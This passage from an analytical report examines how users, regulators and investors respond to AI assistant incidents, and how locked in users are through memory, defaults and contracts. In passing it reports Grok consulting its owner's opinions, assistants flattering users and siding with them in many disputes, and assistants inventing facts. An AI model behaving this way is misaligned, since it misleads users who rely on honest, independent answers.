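Openness worked better in a second case that month. Users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own on a controversial subject. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change. Anyone could repeat the original question to check whether the fix worked.

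Grok's next major scandal involved no concealment. Around the start of 2026, X users used it to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women and some children. As with pollution, the harm fell mostly on outsiders, who had no subscription to cancel. The users responsible were getting what they asked for, so customers had little reason to punish xAI, and that was left to governments. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers. It announced a block on editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing only in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

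### Private conversations in search results

ChatGPT let users create a link to a conversation and tick a box that allowed search engines to find it. In July 2025 the business magazine Fast Company found thousands of these conversations on Google. The conversations didn't name users directly, but *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that several contained details that could help identify them.

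OpenAI's option to make shared chats appear in search results was at most partly hidden. Users had to opt in, and a disclaimer mentioned search results. OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear", but people may have ticked the box thinking they were sharing a chat only with friends. The company removed the option around the end of July, shortly after the chats' appearance in search results was reported, and asked search engines to drop the pages. It gave up very little, because the feature was an experiment that earned no direct revenue.

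That same week, ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million in March. Growth that fast would easily hide the loss of a few hundred thousand angry users.

Three weeks later, reporters found far more Grok conversations on Google. *Fortune* (2025) puts the ChatGPT total at more than 4,500, while *Forbes* counted over 370,000 for Grok. Unlike ChatGPT, Grok did not warn users who clicked its share button that their conversations could appear in search results. The scandal at OpenAI evidently had not led xAI to fix the same problem in Grok, though xAI could have checked for it with one search.

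### Suggestions that looked like ads

In December 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that it had recommended brands such as Peloton and Target in unrelated conversations. The suggestions promoted apps that worked inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI said nobody had paid for them. But its research chief, Mark Chen, admitted that the company "fell short", and OpenAI turned the suggestions off.

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing labeled ads for American users of the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI says the test reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. In *State of AI 2026*, Huang (2026) estimates for the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of ads shown in ChatGPT grew more than sevenfold between March and May.

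Users got rid of confusing suggestions but did not keep advertising out of ChatGPT. The labels are an improvement. OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence the answers, but users cannot check that from a single conversation.

### Faults that the company could not see

In August 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude had gotten worse. Some suspected the company of quietly cutting quality to save money. Anthropic denied this and, on September 17, traced the decline to three bugs.

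The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, but an unrelated change raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The other two bugs, which began on August 25, sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words, including Thai or Chinese ones in answers to English questions.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had run into trouble. People who protested about smart speakers had wanted restrictions like these, which in this case made the fault harder to find.

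Users correctly noticed a problem but, if Anthropic's account is accurate, misjudged the motive. They could not have identified the cause themselves, because a bug and deliberate cost-cutting can produce the same bad answer.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and began running them on the systems that served customers. In the spring of 2026, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, complained for weeks about another decline in quality. In April the company again found three causes. It had reduced how much the tool reasoned by default to make it faster, a bug had kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief had made the tool's work worse. It reversed all three and reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

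The reduced reasoning was a choice rather than a bug, so it comes closer to the hidden behavior that market discipline is supposed to deter. Programmers are unusually good at detecting such a change because they run the code and use the tool for hours every day. It still took several weeks of complaints to establish the causes, and someone asking Claude for advice about a lease would have had much less evidence of a problem.

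### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

In early 2026, people had an easily understood reason to leave ChatGPT and a good rival to move to. Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense on February 27 after refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

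The campaign that followed the agreement shows how fast customers can act once they know about something and object to it. It doesn't test backlash against hidden behavior, because the agreement was public.

The reaction began with a "Cancel ChatGPT" slogan that spread on Reddit and X, along with guides to deleting accounts and moving to Claude (Fortune, 2026). One Reddit post received 30,000 upvotes. Within about a week, a campaign website claimed that more than 2.5 million people had joined the boycott, but according to The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, that total combined website pledges, social media shares and app data. It therefore doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost under 0.3% of its weekly users.

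*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the first weekend of the backlash. American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store.

Few people uninstall an app on a normal day, so even a quadrupling of uninstalls can involve a small share of users. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2% below the previous week. Lee also reports that daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but gives the same two figures for downloads, so one pair may be a mistake. Uninstalling the app also doesn't cancel a subscription.

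ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience by taking every new user from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its audience.

Some of Claude's rise had other causes. It climbed about 100 places in Apple's store between January 28, when it was 124th, and February 22, before the contract dispute reached a crisis. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on February 8. Interest in assistants may also have been rising generally, since downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew 9% that weekend, compared with a usual 2%.

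OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies would not use the service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him admitting that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The company kept the contract, so this was another limited concession in response to complaints. It is also hard to verify, because the Pentagon planned to use the model on a classified network. The company's decision was public, but users have to trust that the model's use follows the terms.

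### What was left of the campaign by the autumn

ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer than the news coverage might suggest. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports that they peaked at about 200% above average in the week of March 9 to 15, according to Huang, and had fallen closer to normal by June.

Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites another set of Sensor Tower figures, in which uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. But the app also had many more users. Techyes reports that ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 168% over the year to January and by 78% over the year to April. Uninstalls per user were therefore only about 30% higher in April than a year earlier (2.32/1.78). If user growth in March was between the January and April figures, uninstalls per user that month were roughly two to three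 times their level a year earlier.

In the United States, Claude kept its gains. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates the shares of the American chatbot app market as follows:

| Assistant | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | About 25% | About 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT lost about a sixth of its American share in three months, a much larger change than Facebook experienced in 2018. The shift also lasted longer than the rush from WhatsApp to Signal in 2021, which mostly faded within a month. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5, but according to Huang, the gap in June was still much narrower than before March.

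ChatGPT was already under pressure before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen by more than 5% in December, while visits to Gemini's had risen by 28%. But Gemini's American app share stayed flat from January to April, so a general drift toward Google can't explain ChatGPT's loss in those months. Claude's growth can. Both the boycott and Claude's popularity with professionals contributed to that growth, but no available figures separate their effects. The campaign probably introduced Claude to many people, who then stayed because they liked it.

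Worldwide, the number of ChatGPT users kept rising:

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Average added per month since the previous count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 | – |
| Early August 2025 | 700 | About 40 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 | About 30 |
| Late July 2026 | Just under 1,000 | Under 20 |
| Late September 2026 | 1,200 | About 100 |

ChatGPT's growth slowed in the five months after the campaign began. On July 28, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, seven months behind target. But OpenAI had already missed that target at the end of 2025, two months before the Pentagon deal, and CTV News attributes the delay to stronger competition.

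The jump in the last row may partly reflect a difference in how users were counted. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, whereas OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) reports 1.2 billion users in total. If the second figure covers more products or a longer period, ChatGPT grew more slowly than the table suggests. Either way, the campaign did not stop OpenAI from growing.

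Paying subscribers may be a better basis than total users for measuring the financial damage, since most users pay nothing. If all 2.5 million supposed boycotters had been subscribers, they would have made up 5% of OpenAI's paying customers, and at $20 a month the company would have lost $600 million a year. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller, but OpenAI has not published the number of cancellations, so outsiders cannot tell how much smaller.

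### What investors can add

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies during all these episodes, so they had no daily share price to show how investors reacted. Alphabet, Google's parent, is the main exception among the makers of leading assistants, and two of its earlier embarrassments moved its share price.

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% on February 8, 2023, wiping out about $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably more worried about Google falling behind than about the error.

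The second case involved hidden behavior. In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google had tuned it to show a range of people without telling users, and the tuning also affected historical pictures where it made no sense. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, and its shares fell more than 4% the following Monday.

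Alphabet's shares regained each loss within about two months. As with Facebook in the spring of 2018, investors seem to have expected more damage than the company suffered, although other news also moved the price in those weeks.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, so investors' reactions to its next incident will be measurable, but the first estimates will be rough. An event study normally needs about a year of earlier prices, and Anthropic has only a few weeks. New shares also tend to be volatile. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, and an incident lowers their value by 1.1%, the average for a data breach. That loss would be too small to detect from a single incident. Averaging over *n* incidents reduces the noise to 4%/√*n*, so it would take about 53 incidents for the loss to be twice the noise.

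Larger scandals would be easier to see in the share price. The listing also gives Anthropic public shareholders, who can sue if the company misleads them. In the earlier studies, the heaviest reputational penalties fell on firms that had deceived their investors. Anthropic could face that kind of penalty if it told shareholders something false about how Claude behaves, even if no user ever noticed.

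## How locked in are the users of AI assistants?

How much an incident costs an AI company depends partly on how easily its users can leave. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a week can open Gemini instead and lose almost nothing. A bank that has spent a year building a customer-service system on one company's model would have to rebuild and retest much of it to switch.

| Users | What they lose by moving | Best available measurement |
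|---|---|---|
| Casual free users | A habit, and the convenience of a default | About 40% already rely on more than one assistant |
| Subscribers with long histories | What the assistant has learned about them | No price for memory; in a small survey, 20% would switch over a 25% price rise |
| People attached to one model | The model itself | None |
| Firms | Instructions, tests and connections built for one model | Descriptions, but no amounts |

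### Using several assistants at once

Most users already use more than one assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. They had used an average of 2.9 of eight assistants in the previous month, calculated by adding up the shares who had used each one. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found a similar average of 2.8 over six months among 170 enthusiasts recruited largely through Reddit.

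Far fewer people rely on more than one assistant. In Zou's survey, only about 43% named different assistants as their main tool for different kinds of task. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, recorded what people did in their browsers and found that about half used chatbots. About 40% of those chatbot users used more than one. The similar figure from independent academic records is reassuring, because Zou works for a company, Profound, and used an online panel.

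Habit keeps some users with their current assistant. Zou asked people to rate their reasons for choosing an assistant, and even Claude's users, who relied on habit least, rated it 3.3 out of 5. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated ChatGPT 4.16 out of 5, while people who had come to it from a rival rated it 2.82. They suggest that people get attached to whichever assistant they try first. But many who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had presumably left before the survey, which would explain some of the gap.

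Market shares have moved quickly. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world's AI assistant users at the end of May 2026 (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*). Its share had never been below half before, according to Hale (2026), *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Among Americans who use generative AI, the share who prefer ChatGPT fell 5.9 percentage points to 33.7% between February and July, while the share who prefer Gemini rose 6.8 points to 18.2% (EMARKETER, *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*).

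These shifts are good evidence that users have alternatives, but weaker evidence that they leave ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT's user numbers kept rising, much of its lost share must come from new users who chose a rival and existing users who added one. For example, someone who takes sensitive questions to Claude but still asks ChatGPT about the weather counts as a user of both.

### What the assistant remembers

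Subscribers seem fairly willing to leave or downgrade over price. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%, or $5 a month on a $20 plan. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, 22% would take a cheaper plan, 14% would stop using AI tools and 43% would keep their current plan. As with Facebook in 2018, fewer people would probably leave than said they would.

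Zou's survey allows a rough comparison between the price rise and hidden behavior. Participants chose repeatedly between two imaginary plans that differed in price and in how the company treated their conversations. From these choices, Zou estimated that the average user valued keeping human reviewers out at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training at $2.97. These estimates suggest that, if users knew about both practices, human review would bother them more than the price rise and training less. The survey choices were also hypothetical, and only 18% of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

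A long-standing subscriber also stands to lose the assistant's memory of them, which is hard to value in money. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all store facts about a user, such as a job or a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created". *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that people who have confided in an assistant for years would find leaving psychologically difficult as well as inconvenient. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of how many users stay because of memory.

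Memories go stale, which is one reason to doubt the strongest version of the lock-in argument. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) models the personal part of a memory's value as shrinking to *ρ*²ᵏ of the original after *k* periods, where *ρ* measures how much of a person's situation and tastes carries over from one period to the next. If *ρ* is 0.95 a month, a year-old memory keeps 0.95²⁴, or 29%, of its personal value. If the user also adds memories at a steady rate, a new assistant that starts with no memories would close half the gap in about seven months and 71% of it in a year.

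The 0.95 figure is only an illustration, and some facts, such as an allergy, never become outdated. But the calculation suggests that ten years of history may not lock someone in much more than two years would.

Memories have also become easier to move. By July 2026, people who knew where to look could easily import them from ChatGPT using Claude's app or website, according to Shanklin's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (2026). 蘇's *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (2026) describes transfers in both directions, with limits that depend on the user's plan and device. In November, Google's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted a tool that imports chat files and memory summaries into Gemini. Assistant companies have a motive to build such tools even if nobody forces them to, because each wants its rivals' users.

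Transfers between AI assistants are imperfect. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta accept whole chat files from other services, while Claude takes a summary of memories. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that the three main assistants have no common format for memories.

Even a complete copy of an assistant's memory may work less well with a different model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. One found that simply sharing memories between models reduced performance, while another found only small differences. The paper also warns that a transfer that works at first may stop working after the next upgrade.

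Users who switch assistants over privacy must give a second company an intimate record of themselves if they want to keep their saved memories. Exporting that record does not delete the first company's copy.

An experiment could measure how locked in users are by finding out how much they would need to be paid to have their assistant's memory of them erased. It could use the bidding method from *PRISM-X* (2026), in which participants talked to four models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers picked one model at random and sold the subscription, at the cost of providing it, to anyone who had bid at least that much. Bids did not affect the price, so participants had no reason to misstate what the subscription was worth to them.

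### Attachment to one model

Estimates of how many people turn to assistants for comfort vary widely. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, or roughly 27 million people nationally. Fewer used them for companionship, whereas about a third of AI users in Zou's survey did. The two surveys covered different populations and used different questions, and neither measured how many people would suffer if they lost a particular model.

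About 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day before OpenAI retired it. They are probably a better guide to lock-in, though some used it for work. They faced an unusual obstacle to switching because no rival sold GPT-4o. Importing their saved memories into another assistant would have preserved the facts but not GPT-4o's personality. *Memory Canonicalization* cites research in which an assistant's tone and persona became less consistent when a different model took over the conversation.

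These users depend on the model more than on the company, and the company can withdraw the model. They may complain loudly if it does, as they did in August 2025, but they are much less likely to complain about flattery, which may be part of why they are attached to the model.

### Developers and the firms that employ them

In principle, software developers can switch most easily. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets a program send requests to hundreds of models through one interface, so developers can sometimes change models by changing a name in the code. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter's records from January to April 2025 and found that developers took up new models quickly, with demand settling within weeks. The four popular apps Fradkin examined all used a mix of models.

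Yet customers did not always switch to a cheaper model that scored higher on tests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it drew use away from the previous Sonnet but not noticeably from other companies' models. It also remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input to Gemini's $1.25, and scored 60% on a programming test to Gemini's 73%. Limits on the free version of Gemini explain some of this. Claude may also have had strengths that the test missed, or developers may have stayed out of habit, but Fradkin's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

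Developers also readily try models that anyone can download. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) counts 11.5 million first uses of such models on OpenRouter and 6.9 million first uses of closed models, in data that end in April 2026. But a first use may be a single message, and one account adds to the count each time it tries another model. The figures show that trying a downloadable model is easy, but they are weak evidence of how many developers moved their work to one.

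Switching AI models takes a large firm a lot of work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which model performs best, so a firm that switches has to test its instructions again. The paper also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, in which respondents said that investment in instructions, safety filters and automated workflows could make switching more expensive. Staying with the same model has drawbacks too, because a customization built for one version may work worse after an update.

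Assistants that act for their users add to lock-in. An assistant that reads a firm's mail, edits its files and pays its bills needs a login and permissions for each system, and staff need to know what it may do without approval. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, makes these connections easier to reuse. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that logins and ways of calling tools still differ between providers, so switching can become harder even as the price of using a model falls. Households that let an assistant manage their calendar and shopping face the same problem on a smaller scale.

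A contract can keep a firm from switching assistants even when the technology doesn't. If a firm has prepaid $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees and leaves with eight months remaining, it gives up $240,000 of service. A large customer can negotiate an exit clause, but the employee who notices a fault usually has no say in the contract. Among users of Microsoft's Copilot in Zou's survey, 20% had a plan paid for by their employer or school, and 8% paid for their own. Among ChatGPT users, 7% had a plan paid for by their employer or school, and 25% paid for their own.

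### The assistant that comes with the phone

Many people never choose an assistant. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that phone users often talk to whichever assistant the operating system offers first. Among people who used a built-in assistant, Google's old Assistant was still nearly as widely used as ChatGPT. The report attributes this to its years as the default on Android phones. In *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*, EMARKETER expected Gemini to keep gaining on ChatGPT largely because of Google's reach. Some of the change in market shares may therefore reflect defaults rather than dissatisfaction.

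Gemini is also reaching iPhone users, because Apple has agreed to use it for the phone's AI features. KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute, argues that Google is extending the default deals that helped it dominate search to cover assistants. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, gave Google a special regulatory status for its power in search. It left the Gemini assistant out but said it would keep that decision under review.

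In July 2026 the European Union ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android features (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The order covers 11 features (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside other apps (Siddiqui, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, 2026).

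Google objected that this deep access would endanger users' security. The concern is reasonable, since an assistant that can act inside a banking app can also do harm there. But the objection also serves Google's interests, because its own assistant already has the access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* finds that the final order left Google with more control than the April draft did.

### When the rival has the same fault

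Even if switching assistants cost nothing, a user would gain only the difference between the two companies' behavior, and nothing if both behaved the same way. Zou's estimate of $2.97 a month for keeping conversations out of training comes to about $36 a year. If a rival's practices do $30 of harm a year, leaving saves $6, so a user who finds the current assistant $7 a year better in other ways will stay.

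Flattery is probably the most common fault among AI assistants, because developers train them partly on users' approval. A user who leaves one flattering assistant may well switch to another.

Companies can still compete to fix a fault they share if customers notice it. Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about assistants. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned invented facts and only 5 mentioned flattery. Both problems affect many assistants. A company can expect users to notice and reward it if its assistant stops inventing citations, but the assistant may seem less helpful if it stops flattering them.

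Competition can still produce assistants that differ from one another. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that divide their effort between skills to climb public rankings. Developers with similar methods can end up with the same strengths and weaknesses, while those with different advantages may specialize. A company could in principle specialize in candor, but only if the ranking measured it or customers could recognize it some other way.

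The same difficulty arises with stored conversations. An assistant that remembers its users has to store information about them, and companies may differ in what else they do with it. But roughly 60% of the users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so they could hardly have chosen a rival for its policy on training.

Using two assistants can help users catch errors. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) followed ten people for four days, and one of them would paste ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, ask for supporting evidence, and then have ChatGPT check that evidence. This works if the assistants make different mistakes. Suppose each assistant wrongly takes the user's side in 51% of quarrels, the average in Cheng and colleagues' tests. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 26% of quarrels, and a second opinion will often reveal the problem.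 If they err in the same cases, both will be wrong in 51%, and the second opinion will only make the user more confident.

People who run a downloaded model on their own computer avoid some of the shared faults, because their conversations stay private and nobody can replace the model without their knowledge. People who use the same model through OpenRouter get neither protection, because their requests go to a company's servers. Neither option changes how much the developer trained the model to flatter users.
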